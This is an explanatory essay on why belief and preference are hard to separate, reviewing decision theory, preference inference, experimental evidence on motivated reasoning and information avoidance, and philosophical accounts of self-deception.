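This assumes that carrying an umbrella counts as a loss of 1 whatever the weather. That isn't true for Ruth. She agrees with Peter about the chance of rain and how bad it is to get wet, but she hardly notices an umbrella in the rain and feels silly carrying one in the sun.

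| | Chance of rain | Cost of getting wet | Cost of carrying in rain | Cost of carrying when dry | Expected cost without umbrella | Expected cost with umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 10% | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Peter | 40% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ruth | 40% | 2 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

Ruth thinks rain is four times as likely as Joan does, but the two will make the same choice after any forecast. In each kind of weather, probability times cost is the same for both of them, and a forecast changes those products in the same proportion.

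Decision theorists call preferences like Ruth's "state-dependent utility". An agent's expected utility for an act A is the sum of P(K) × U(A, K) over the states K. The sum stays the same if we replace P with any probabilities Q that rule out the same states, and U(A, K) with U(A, K) × P(K)/Q(K). Leonard Savage's method of deriving probabilities from choices avoids this ambiguity by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state, but the agent's choices can't confirm that assumption.

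Bets don't separate belief from preference either. Someone who will pay up to 40p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains may think rain is 40 per cent likely, or may think it is 10 per cent likely but find a pound six times as useful on a wet day as on a dry one, because they will need a taxi.

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the mathematics, makes the ambiguity worse. It gives a probability P and a desirability V to every proposition, including "it rains" and "I take the umbrella". A proposition's desirability is the average over the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. If we set the scale so that the agent's overall prospects have a desirability of 0, we can then replace P and V with

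P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + cV(X))

V′(X) = V(X) / (1 + cV(X))

for any number c that keeps 1 + cV(X) above zero. The agent's ranking of every proposition stays the same. For example, suppose rain has a probability of 20 per cent and a desirability of −4, and dry weather has 80 per cent and +1. With c at 1/8, rain has 10 per cent and −8, and dry weather has 90 per cent and about +0.89.

When c is positive, the formula raises the probability of whatever the agent likes and lowers that of whatever it dislikes, much as wishful thinking would. A realist and a wishful thinker can therefore have identical preferences. The ambiguity disappears only if there is no limit to how good or how bad things could be, because c must then be zero.

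### When the agent may also be irrational

Joan, Peter and Ruth all choose sensibly given their beliefs and desires. If agents can also make mistakes, many more explanations fit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases. They assume the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so more observation can't help. Even then, any reward function fits the behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner.

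Take a man who never opens letters from the tax office. The natural explanation is that he wants to stay out of trouble but dread gets in the way. His behaviour is equally consistent with three odd explanations:

- He has no goals, and his planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- He wants to do exactly what he does, and he is perfectly rational.
- He wants to do anything except what he does, and he always picks the worst option.

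Preferring the simplest explanation does not favour the natural one if simplicity is measured, as Armstrong and Mindermann measure it, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The three odd explanations are among the simplest by this measure, because a short program can construct each from the behaviour itself. The natural explanation needs more information, since it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

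We can't even determine whether the man wants trouble or wants to avoid it by choosing the simplest explanation. If we reverse both his reward function and how his planner responds to it, his predicted behaviour stays the same and the program describing him hardly gets longer. A machine that tried to help him without further assumptions would risk causing him at least half the worst loss that any machine could.

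The argument is limited because program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture, with qualitative support, that sensible explanations are complex. Their argument also assumes an observer who sees only behaviour. They conclude that inferring someone's goals takes "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational. One might be that a man who looks upset when he is fined didn't want the fine.

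In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that anyone can objectively measure whether a system has a goal. They criticise a definition on which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it optimises for that goal. A mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and all three goals predict the same path. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for a mouse that wants some, so even random wandering is consistent with the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures describe how well a system fits the observer's model.

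But that fit isn't arbitrary. If we put a yellow sponge in the maze, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants yellow things should behave differently. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can be useful if researchers are open about their modelling assumptions. Changing one of an agent's goals can also be enough to test for biased belief, even without a complete account of its goals.

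### Honest reasons to discount evidence

Even if we know what an agent wants, it may have an honest reason to resist unwelcome evidence. The delivery robot that saw a glint and raised its estimate of ice from 20 per cent to only 25 would be correct if it had learned that bare tarmac on this street glints 60 per cent of the time. It seemed biased because we expected an estimate of 50 per cent, which assumed that bare tarmac glints only 20 per cent of the time.

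Two unbiased people can also draw opposite conclusions about how far to trust a source, because their prior beliefs differ. Suppose an inspector declares a bridge unsafe. Two people with no stake in the bridge think the inspector is equally likely to be competent or merely guessing. A competent inspector would be right 90 per cent of the time. One person was 90 per cent sure that the bridge was safe. By Bayes's rule, they should now be 79 per cent sure, and their confidence that the inspector is competent should fall to 26 per cent. The other was 90 per cent sure that the bridge was unsafe, so their confidence that the inspector is competent should rise to 62 per cent.

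Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, call this kind of ambiguity the observational equivalence problem. Someone who rejects a report on climate change may be protecting a belief, or may have little trust in climate scientists. Even moving away from the evidence can be rational. For example, if a well-informed rival with opposite interests recommends a supplier, you have a reason to choose another. Druckman and McGrath also hold that people who want to be accurate judge evidence independently of their prior belief on the question, but the bridge example suggests that this is too strict.

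Gershman (2019) similarly argues that Bayesian reasoners can keep a whole theory despite contrary evidence by changing their supporting assumptions. For example, when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune.

*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021) proves that, under one natural way of modelling motivated belief, every motivated reasoner has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent" who holds the same beliefs after any evidence. Suppose the evidence so far makes a drug equally likely to be safe or dangerous, but its inventor's hopes triple the odds that it is safe. The inventor is then 75 per cent confident that it is safe. If a new report favours danger by three to one, the inventor's confidence falls to 50 per cent. An unmotivated Bayesian who started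 at 75 per cent would also fall to 50 per cent, and the two would hold the same beliefs after every further report.

Little's result implies that we can't tell whether someone's beliefs are motivated just by watching how they respond to information. They may resist evidence for other reasons, and their beliefs may be motivated even if there is a Bayesian explanation for them.

### Change the goal

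If Joan's estimate of the chance of rain is wishful, it should depend on how much she minds getting wet. We could test this by lending her suede shoes, which rain would damage, and asking her again. A Bayesian with an unusual prior has no reason to revise the chance of rain because of new shoes, so this test can separate people who are equivalent under Little's theorem.

It is hard to change a person's goal in an experiment without changing anything else. Many experiments on political reasoning describe the same study as reaching a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, or attribute the same policy to one party or the other. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that these designs often change other things that affect reasoning. For instance, an unwelcome conclusion may also be surprising, which is a fair reason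 to suspect a study's methods whatever the reader hopes. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that nobody has yet manipulated people's motives cleanly.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tried to get round this by varying the order in which people received information. In one experiment, some people learned which side of a proposal they would have to argue for before they read about it, and others learned afterwards. Both groups ended up with the same information, so the order should make no difference to a Bayesian. The order did matter in this experiment, but not in a companion experiment in which people learned which party backed the proposal.

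An order effect still doesn't prove biased updating. People remember a vague text better if they know beforehand what it is about, even when they don't care about the subject. Someone preparing a speech may also concentrate on the facts they can use. The goal has then affected which facts they took in, but they may have weighed those facts fairly.

Another design that Little and Nunnari review tests trust in sources directly. Researchers ask a person for an estimate that the person considers equally likely to be too high or too low. They then show the person a message, which may be true or false, that the answer is higher than the estimate. To that person, a true message and a false one were equally likely to say "higher", so the message gives no reason to trust or distrust its source. If people trust welcome messages more, different priors can't explain it.

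With software, we can train several copies of an agent on the same recorded observations and change only the reward. One set of robots could deliver parcels and another could grit icy streets. Both sets need to detect ice, but ice is bad news only for the delivery robots. If the delivery robots consistently gave lower probabilities of ice than the gritting robots for the same images, that would suggest biased updating. The recordings have to be fixed in advance, because robots that gathered their own data would visit different streets. If there were no difference, we could rule out only bias from the motive we had varied.

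### Pay for accuracy

People may say things they don't believe out of loyalty or carelessness. Paying them for accuracy makes this cost them money. Suppose we ask Peter for the probability of rain and pay him £1 minus the square of his error, counting rain as 1 and dry weather as 0. Whatever he believes, he can expect to earn the most by reporting it. If he believes the probability is 40 per cent, he can expect 76p for saying so and 67p for saying 10 per cent.

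Paying people for accurate answers can help us find out what they believe. If someone's answer changes when we pay them, their earlier answer may have been insincere, or they may now be thinking harder. If it doesn't change, they probably believe it, but we still can't tell whether they reached it through wishful thinking or from an honest prior.

Paying people for accurate forecasts shares a problem with bets, because their answers can depend on how useful the money would be in each outcome. A person who thinks rain is 10 per cent likely, but who finds money six times as useful in the rain, would do best to answer 40 per cent. Paying everyone a month later would help, since today's weather would no longer affect what they could do with the money.

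Researchers can't check the answers to many political questions, so they can't pay people for answering correctly. Little and Nunnari instead rewarded people for predicting how many others would support a proposal, which measures a slightly different belief. Researchers can also simply encourage people to be accurate. *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion* reports that, in a survey about an energy law, explicitly encouraging people to form an accurate opinion affected how much party loyalty shaped their views.

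### Offer information

What people choose to find out can reveal more than the choices they make afterwards. Joan would pay up to 0.7 for a perfect forecast, because she could then carry the umbrella only on the one day in ten when it rained. Peter would pay only 0.4, because he expects to carry it on four days in ten. (Ruth would pay the same as Joan, so state-dependent utility defeats this test too.)

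A preference for agreeable sources is hard to interpret. Druckman and McGrath discuss a study in which people who were more certain about global warming later chose less conservative media. They may have wanted reassurance, or they may have thought the media they chose were more reliable. A clearer test would offer a sealed result from a source the person already trusts. Someone who refused it when it was free and relevant to a decision would probably dread the answer or doubt their ability to use it well. Even so, their current belief might be accurate.

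Accepting the result doesn't show that someone is unbiased either. Bronnikov, who models how people choose information, separates reasoners who are aware of their own motives from those who aren't. Someone unaware of their motives will probably expect to interpret the result correctly, and so has little reason to refuse it. The test will therefore tend to detect bias mainly in people who already suspect they have it.

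### Look inside

We can't tell from a machine's behaviour whether it stores a 20 per cent chance of rain and a desirability of −4, or a 10 per cent chance and a desirability of −8. If the designers gave the machine labelled variables for probability and desirability, we can read them.

Trained neural networks rarely have labelled variables to read, but researchers can train a probe, a second program that tries to predict some fact from the network's internal activity. Suppose a probe can detect ice from a robot's network activity while the robot drives as if the street were clear. The robot's camera and early processing must have registered the ice. This wouldn't show that the robot believed there was ice, since its planner might not use that activity. To test whether it does, we could alter the activity and see whether the robot changes its route. We would also need to know what the robot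 should have believed. *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) treats this requirement as central to measuring bias.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems, and even different parts of one system, can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against probing for beliefs, because probing usually tracks the activity of a single network as its inputs change. We could also check the probe's answers, since we would know which images contained ice.

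Armstrong and Mindermann also don't allow their observer to use internal evidence, but even with that evidence, someone must decide which internal quantity counts as a belief. Some systems have no such quantity. A Q-learner, for example, stores only the values of actions. If it leaves its umbrella at home, it might store −0.8 for leaving it and −1 for carrying it. These values fit Joan, Peter and Ruth equally well, and the learner has no separate estimate of rain that could show which of them it resembles.

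## How good is the evidence that people believe what suits them?

Unlike a Q-learner, people can say how likely they think rain is, and researchers have spent decades testing whether wishes affect such answers. The evidence is strongest that some people avoid unpleasant information even when it is free, and that people generally judge unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. The evidence that wishes change what people see is much weaker, and researchers still disagree about whether people give good news more weight than bad news.

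### Investors who don't log in

Investors who hear that the stock market has fallen can guess that their savings have too, and can either log in to see how much they have lost or put it off. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) studied this choice using login records from Swedish pension savers and American clients of the investment company Vanguard. According to *The Meerkat Effect* (Gherzi, Egan and colleagues, 2014), a 1 per cent rise in the market, compared with its average over the previous four days, went with about 1 per cent more logins in Sweden and 5 to 6 per cent more in the United States. Karlsson and colleagues called this pattern the ostrich effect.

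In *Financial Attention*, Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues later followed individual investors and found that logins fell by 9.5 per cent after market declines. But Gherzi and colleagues describe an earlier version of the analysis in which only about 14 per cent of investors showed a statistically significant link between returns and logins, partly because many rarely logged in. Of that 14 per cent, 79 per cent were ostriches, who logged in less when the market fell, and 21 per cent logged in more.

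Gherzi and colleagues tracked the logins of 617 British investors from 2004 to 2009 and found that they logged in more after both rises and falls in the market, even at weekends, when they couldn't trade. The researchers had expected the ostrich effect, in which investors check their portfolios less after falls. But these investors were unusually active, logging in on 37 per cent of trading days, and they were the small minority of the 19,251 people invited who completed a survey. The ostrich effect may therefore be more typical of people saving for a pension, who can ignore the market for months without much harm.

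A market index is only a rough guide to what someone's own shares are doing. Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Utility*, used records from a British share-dealing platform that showed exactly what each investor owned. Investors logged in more when a share they had recently bought had gained value than when it had lost value, whatever the market as a whole was doing. Among those who logged in on a Saturday, people whose new share had gained on the Friday were more likely to log in again on the Sunday, although nothing could have changed overnight. (This is compatible with the meerkats, since an investor might check more often when the market falls but less often when their latest purchase is the problem.)

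The results of three experiments were consistent. In the first, the researchers emailed investors the recent performance of their largest holding, then offered to pay them for completing a survey about it. Investors whose holding had risen were 20.8 per cent more likely to complete the survey. In the second, doubling the payment made less difference than whether the holding had risen or fallen. In the third, offering extra information about the holding had little effect on whether people took part.

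These investors already knew about their losses, so they were avoiding an unpleasant thought rather than protecting a false belief. This still affected their trading, because investors have to log in to trade. People with a loss on a recent purchase traded their other shares less, and the drop in logins accounted for all or nearly all of this.

The same habit appears in everyday banking. The World Economic Forum's *What is the 'ostrich effect'* (2018) describes research on logins to personal bank accounts, which concludes that people's inattention depends on how the information will make them feel as well as on its practical advantages and drawbacks. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues note that people check their accounts less when they are deep in debt or have spent a lot, and that checking more often could save them substantial penalty charges.

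### Refusing a test result

When James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced, he asked not to be told about a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) combined 92 studies and six survey datasets, covering 564,497 people in 25 countries, and found that 30.3 per cent of people avoided medical information or were likely to.

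This figure covers more than motivated ignorance. It includes people who put off seeing a doctor, who don't return for results, or who merely say they would probably avoid a test. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) uses a stricter definition, under which people actively avoid information only if they know it is available and are unwilling to receive it even if it is free.

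The stricter definition can make a large difference. Golman and colleagues describe a survey of over 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had taken a test, 18 per cent never went back for the result, but only 23 per cent of these, or about 4 per cent of everyone tested, said it was because they were afraid of the result. The true figure may be higher, since some people may have been embarrassed to admit they were afraid, but it is probably well below 18 per cent.

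The evidence is clearer when people have to pay to avoid a test result, because a lack of time or the price of a clinic can't explain that choice. In an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff, 5 per cent of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had one type of herpes virus, and 16 per cent did so for a second type, which most participants considered more serious.

In their meta-analysis, Offer and colleagues estimate that avoidance is lowest for diabetes, at 24 per cent, and highest for two incurable brain diseases, Huntington's (40 per cent) and Alzheimer's (41 per cent). We would expect this if people weighed dread against usefulness, since a diagnosis is less useful when the disease can't be cured. But the Alzheimer's estimate comes from only three studies, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2 to 81 per cent.

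Anxiety correlated only weakly with avoidance (0.14), accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation between people. Fear of stigma (0.36) and feeling overwhelmed by information (0.26) were more closely related to avoidance, and people who trusted the medical system avoided information less (−0.25). People who expect others to shun them have a strategic reason to avoid a diagnosis, while distrust of doctors is an honest reason to place less value on what they report. Most of the studies were observational, so these correlations don't establish causes, and only 3 per cent were preregistered.

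### Choosing what to hear and remember

People also tend to favour sources that agree with them. In experiments by Brock and Balloun in the 1960s, participants listened to speeches through static, which they could clear by pressing a button. Smokers pressed more often during a speech denying that smoking causes cancer than during one affirming it, while non-smokers did the reverse. Participants who prayed often also cleared less static from a speech against Christianity, though this link was weaker and was statistically significant in only three of the four experiments.

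People also avoid feedback about themselves. Eil and Rao gave people an IQ test or had other participants rate their attractiveness, then told them part of the result. Those who had done worse than they expected were less likely to ask for the rest, and Golman and colleagues report that some were willing to pay not to see it.

According to Hutmacher and colleagues, a meta-analysis confirms that people generally prefer information that agrees with them, but results vary widely between studies. One difficulty is that motivated people might instead seek out information that disagrees with them. Highly prejudiced people, for example, pay close attention to information that contradicts a stereotype so that they can explain it away. If researchers count both seeking and avoiding such information as signs of motivated reasoning, hardly any result can be evidence against motivated reasoning.

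Memory raises the same problem. A supporter might forget a politician's scandal, or remember it well to have an excuse ready. Hutmacher and colleagues report that people remember agreeable information better on average, but the effect is small and inconsistent. This is weak support for one kind of selective search. Better evidence comes from the box experiments on planning, where people stopped thinking ahead after a large loss, although that made them too pessimistic.

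### Seeing what you want

Balcetis and Dunning asked whether wishes can change what people see. They said participants would get a pleasant or an unpleasant food, depending on whether the computer showed them a farm animal or a sea creature. The key picture could be seen as a donkey or a seal. Most people reported seeing the animal linked to the pleasant food.

But people could have seen one animal and reported the other. Firestone and Scholl, the best-known critics of this research, argue that many supposed effects on perception are really effects on judgement or attention, or reflect what participants think the experimenter wants.

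Leong, Hughes and colleagues (2019) tried to separate perception from reporting. They showed people blends of a face and a scene, made them want to see one or the other, and asked which was stronger. They then analysed the answers with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence moves a marker until it reaches one of two answers.

In this model, a wish can affect answers in two ways. If an image is perfectly balanced and the marker starts midway, each answer comes up half the time. If a wish moves the starting point to 60 per cent of the way from "scene" to "face", the person will answer "face" 60 per cent of the time, even with no change in how they process the image. The same 60 per cent could result if the marker starts midway but drifts slightly towards "face" as the person looks. Response times distinguish the two. With the shifted starting point, "face" answers take about three quarters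 as long as "scene" answers on average, whereas with the drift, both take equally long.

Leong and colleagues found both kinds of bias, and interpreted the drift as a change in perception. The drift was also related to activity in brain areas that respond to faces or scenes. Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, object that a tendency to favour one answer could grow while a person is looking, and that this would also appear as drift. They add that rewards change the drift even in tasks where people choose a movement without judging what they see.

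Wolf and colleagues used eye movements to measure perception without relying on what people say. When we follow a moving dot, our eyes automatically track its speed. In the study, 20 people followed two dots, one after the other, and said which was faster. Half of them earned 10 cents for correctly choosing the first dot and 1 cent for correctly choosing the second, and the payments were reversed for the rest. People's answers shifted towards the better-paid dot, but their eye movements did not.

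The shift in answers doesn't require wishful thinking, because participants could have seen the dots accurately, been unsure which was faster, and chosen the answer that paid best. A participant who thinks there is a probability p that the first dot was faster can expect 10p cents for choosing it and 1 − p cents for choosing the second. Choosing the first therefore pays more whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

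In another experiment, 60 people looked for faint digits in two places, one of which usually contained digits worth more money. Differences in how well they detected the digits came from where they chose to look. In two smaller experiments, differences in what people saw in ambiguous pictures, including the seal and donkey, also came from where they looked. So some of Balcetis and Dunning's participants may really have seen the animal they wanted, because they looked at the parts of the picture that resembled it. That would be selective sampling within a single picture.

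Wolf and colleagues conclude that motivation affects how people look and respond, but not how they perceive. That is a strong conclusion to draw from small samples and one task with moving dots, and they preregistered only the experiment with digits. But it fits Alexander's view that the brain keeps reward away from perception, and nobody has yet produced a clear case of wishes changing perception when people look at the same thing in the same way. (People who miss a gorilla in a scan are ignoring something irrelevant to their task, whether or not they would like to see it.)

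### Double-checking bad news

In 1990, Kunda proposed that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that seems reasonable to them. In one experiment she described, students who were led to believe that introversion helps people succeed began to see themselves as less extroverted. But most of them had been extroverts, and they still considered themselves extroverted, because they could remember enough to justify changing their opinion of themselves somewhat but not enough to conclude they were introverts.

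Ditto and Lopez showed how a search for justification can work. They gave people a strip of paper that supposedly tested saliva for an enzyme deficiency but never changed colour. They told some participants that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. The second group waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to test themselves again.

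Checking a surprising result is sensible, and a healthy young person has good reason to be surprised by a deficiency. But someone who checks only bad results makes the same mistake as the manager who threw away bad forecasts. Suppose a test is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a sick person repeats it once if the first result is bad, then accepts the second result. The chance of a false all-clear is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent, almost twice the chance with a single test.

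Hutmacher and colleagues distinguish between thinking harder about unwelcome evidence, as these participants did, and thinking about it differently. For example, people can compare a politician they dislike with how politicians ought to behave, and one they like with how other politicians actually behave. Both comparisons are legitimate, so each conclusion seems justified. People can think both harder and differently, and researchers know little about when they do one or the other.

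The best-known political example is a 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one that it doesn't. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing, and their views ended up further apart. But people who already have strong beliefs can have honest reasons to doubt a study that contradicts them, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of wanting to be right.

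Babcock and colleagues ran a stronger experiment, in which people played the plaintiff or defendant in a legal dispute. Some learned their role before reading the case and others afterwards. They all then predicted the judge's decision, for which they were paid if accurate, and tried to negotiate a settlement. Those who knew their role while reading made more self-serving predictions and failed to reach agreement more often. Prior beliefs about the case can't explain the difference, because the experimenters assigned the roles. But people who already knew their role may have noticed and remembered more of what helped their side.

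More recently, Celniker and Ditto asked people whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then had them judge the methods of an invented study, with or without knowing its results. Hutmacher and colleagues report that beliefs and wishes both contributed to bias. The two are still hard to separate, because someone may believe that a policy works partly because they support it.

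According to Hutmacher and colleagues, the clearest instance of motivated reasoning is that people judge unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. They report that researchers have replicated the basic effect many times with different methods. The size of the effect is harder to establish, because there is no correct score to compare people's judgements with. If one reader gives a study's methods 6 out of 10 and another gives them 4, we don't know which of them is biased.

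### Is good news more persuasive?

In a well-known set of experiments, Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their risk of misfortunes such as illness or burglary, then told them the average risk of each and asked them to estimate again. People changed their estimates more when the average was lower than their own figure than when it was higher. Sharot and colleagues concluded that people learn more from good news than from bad.

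Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) replied that this could be a statistical artefact. Suppose, for example, that 20 per cent of people get a certain illness. Anna smokes, which doubles her risk, and she thinks the average risk is 25 per cent, so she puts her own at 50 per cent. Ben has a healthy lifestyle, which halves his risk, and he thinks the average is 15 per cent, so he puts his own at 7.5 per cent.

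| | Average they assumed | First estimate | Estimate after hearing 20% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 25% | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
| Ben | 15% | 7.5% | 10% | +2.5 points |

Anna and Ben were both wrong about the average by 5 points, and both correct their estimates perfectly. Yet Anna, who gets good news, moves four times as far as Ben, who gets bad news. She moves further even as a share of the gap between the first estimate and the average: she moves a third of the gap, and Ben moves a fifth. People with high estimates are more likely to get good news in this task, and the same correction to the average changes a high estimate by more.

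The task can also misclassify the news. If Ben had thought the average was 30 per cent, he would have put his own risk at 15. Learning that the average was 20 would then be good news, and he should lower his estimate to 10. But the experimenters would count it as bad news, because 20 is higher than 15, and would conclude from his lower estimate that he had refused to accept it.

Asking about pleasant events, such as winning a prize, can test this explanation. Wishful thinking would make people respond more to a high average, whereas the arithmetic would make them respond more to a low one, as Anna did, and so appear pessimistic. Shah and colleagues found no optimistic bias for pleasant events. Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied that flaws in those experiments had hidden the bias, and that it appeared for pleasant events once they corrected the flaws. They also reported that people stayed closer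 to Bayes's rule after good news than after bad. Burton and colleagues (2022) then found apparent asymmetries with neutral events, where neither a high average nor a low one is good news.

Hutmacher and colleagues leave the dispute open. But the results with neutral events seem a serious problem for the original task, because they show that it can detect a bias even when people have no outcome to wish for. To show bias, researchers need to know how much each person should have revised their beliefs, not only that some revisions were larger than others.

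When an experiment specifies how reliable the news is, researchers can use Bayes's rule to calculate how much people should change their beliefs. Mobius and colleagues ran such an experiment, giving people positive or negative signals about their own ability. Golman and colleagues report that the participants changed their beliefs more after positive signals than after negative ones, but less than Bayes's rule required in both cases.

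Another experiment that Golman and colleagues describe seems to show the same asymmetry, but has a plausible alternative explanation. Peysakhovich and Karmarkar presented a gamble that paid if someone drew a red ball from an urn of 100. Participants knew only the minimum and maximum number of red balls. They offered more to play when the minimum rose, but their offers stayed the same when the maximum fell. Suppose the urn contained between 20 and 80 red balls. A cautious person who judges the gamble by its worst case would value it as a 20 per cent chance of winning. Raising the minimum to 40 would double that chance, but lowering the maximum to 60 would leave it unchanged. This person would behave like the participants without ignoring bad news.

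Michael Thaler avoided some of these problems by using the trust-in-sources test that Little and Nunnari review. In this test, an unbiased person has no reason to trust a message saying "higher" more than one saying "lower", but on politically charged questions, people trusted messages more when they suited their party.

This is among the better evidence for biased updating, but it relies on people considering their first estimate equally likely to be too high or too low. Suppose someone gives an estimate of 50 but thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the answer is higher. If false sources always report the opposite of the truth, this person should be 60 per cent confident in a source that says "higher" and 40 per cent confident in one that says "lower". A modest error in the first estimate can therefore look like a 20-point bias.

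### How far wishes go

Selective sampling is the best-supported kind of filtering, partly because researchers can observe it without asking people what they believe. Its effects are mostly modest. Vanguard's clients logged in about a tenth less after the market fell, and most people in the herpes experiment chose to get their result rather than give up $10 to avoid it. Biased updating is common when people evaluate arguments, but it is less certain that it occurs when they receive a plain number. There is little evidence that people's wishes, rather than the demands of a task, determine which features of a scene they represent.

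Even where bias is common, it has limits. Hutmacher and colleagues cite the principle that people reason in a motivated way only as far as practical life allows. Believing in your talent may help you train, but there is little point in thinking you are a great athlete if your next race will prove you wrong. Paying people to be accurate, or telling them that they are biased, somewhat reduces the bias. In politics, people may also give up a favoured view once the evidence against it reaches a tipping point.

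Being good at reasoning does not reliably make people less biased. Some studies link scientific reasoning ability and open-mindedness to less bias, while others find that people use their abilities to defend what they already believe. Some recent studies find no stable differences between people in how biased they are.

It also isn't clear which kinds of wish produce bias. Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that the most important factor may be how closely a belief is tied to a person's identity. Thaler's results fit this suggestion. When he used his method on questions where one answer was happier news but had no bearing on people's politics or abilities, he found no general tendency to trust the happier answer. But Palminteri and colleagues found biased learning in simple reward tasks that had nothing to do with participants' identities. They don't know whether the same brain mechanism causes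 both kinds of bias.

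## Why would people have evolved or learned to deceive themselves?

Someone who overrates their own strength may pick a fight and lose it. Evolution and experience should both discourage such mistakes, yet people often believe what suits them. Most explanations hold that a false belief can do its holder more good than harm, for example by helping them impress other people or persist at a hard task. These theories have more to explain if self-deception means lying to yourself, which would take far more elaborate mental machinery than reading the evidence carelessly.

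### One person, two beliefs

Suppose a husband believes that his wife is faithful, despite strong evidence that she is having an affair. If he has lied to himself, it seems he must believe both that she is faithful and that she is not.

Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, allows for this by dividing the mind into partly independent structures of beliefs, desires and memories. The husband can then believe in one part of his mind that his wife is unfaithful and in another that she isn't. He never believes the contradiction "she is and she isn't", because the two beliefs stay in separate parts. The unwelcome belief causes the welcome one, despite being a reason against it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, Davidson doesn't treat the parts as separate agents, and compares the self-deceiver's mind to a brain after "a perhaps self-inflicted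 lobotomy".

Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, thinks it is a mistake to compare self-deception with lying. When people say "unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car", they mean only that they could be wrong. In this sense, people can deceive themselves without intending to and without ever having believed the truth. In one of Mele's examples, Sid is in love with his classmate Roz. When she refuses to date him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, he concludes that she is playing hard to get. In another, a historian who hopes that Plato shared her views searches his works for signs that he did. Desire biases how they handle the evidence, but neither sets out to believe something false.

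In an experiment by Kunda, 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine causes a breast disease in women whose advanced stages are associated with cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, who were not at risk, consumption made much less difference. When the article described only modest dangers, women who consumed a lot were as convinced as those who consumed little. Anything the heavy consumers already knew about caffeine would have applied to both versions, so the threat seems to have made the difference. These women may have looked harder for flaws or read less carefully, and Mele points out that neither requires a plan to deceive oneself.

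Davidson would ask why people would mishandle evidence if they hadn't first noticed that it counts against what they want to believe. Mele answers that evidence can feel threatening before a person has worked out what it supports on balance.

In two well-known experiments, people seem to hold both beliefs at once. In the first, Gur and Sackeim played people recordings of voices. Some denied that a voice was their own while their skin showed the electrical response that usually accompanies hearing oneself. Mele replies that a body can react to a sound without the person believing anything about it, and that other researchers found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances.

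In the second, Quattrone and Tversky had people hold a forearm in cold water until they couldn't bear it. They then told some that higher tolerance was a sign of a healthy heart, and others that lower tolerance was. On the next trial, people's tolerance tended to shift in the direction they had been told was healthy, but most denied trying to change it. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of the deniers also knew, at some level, that they had tried. But to shift that way, they only needed to want a healthy result and know what it would look like. Similarly, Mele says, a woman might go to law school to win her parents' love without believing, even unconsciously, that this is why she went.

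Mele's account is simpler than Davidson's and covers the ordinary cases, but it has to explain why people often judge something accurately even when they want it to be true. One answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, is that people guard against whichever mistake would be worse for them. Suppose Josh loves a brand of chocolate and hopes that its makers don't exploit farmers. He would hate to give it up needlessly, so he demands a lot of evidence before he believes that they do. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation and could lose his credibility by wrongly trusting the makers, he would take the same evidence more seriously, although he would still hope that it was wrong.

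### Persuading other people

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others. Conscious liars may give themselves away through shifty eyes, sweaty palms or a croaky voice, but someone who believes the lie has nothing to hide. Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel later added that sincere mistakes take less mental effort than lies and attract milder punishment.

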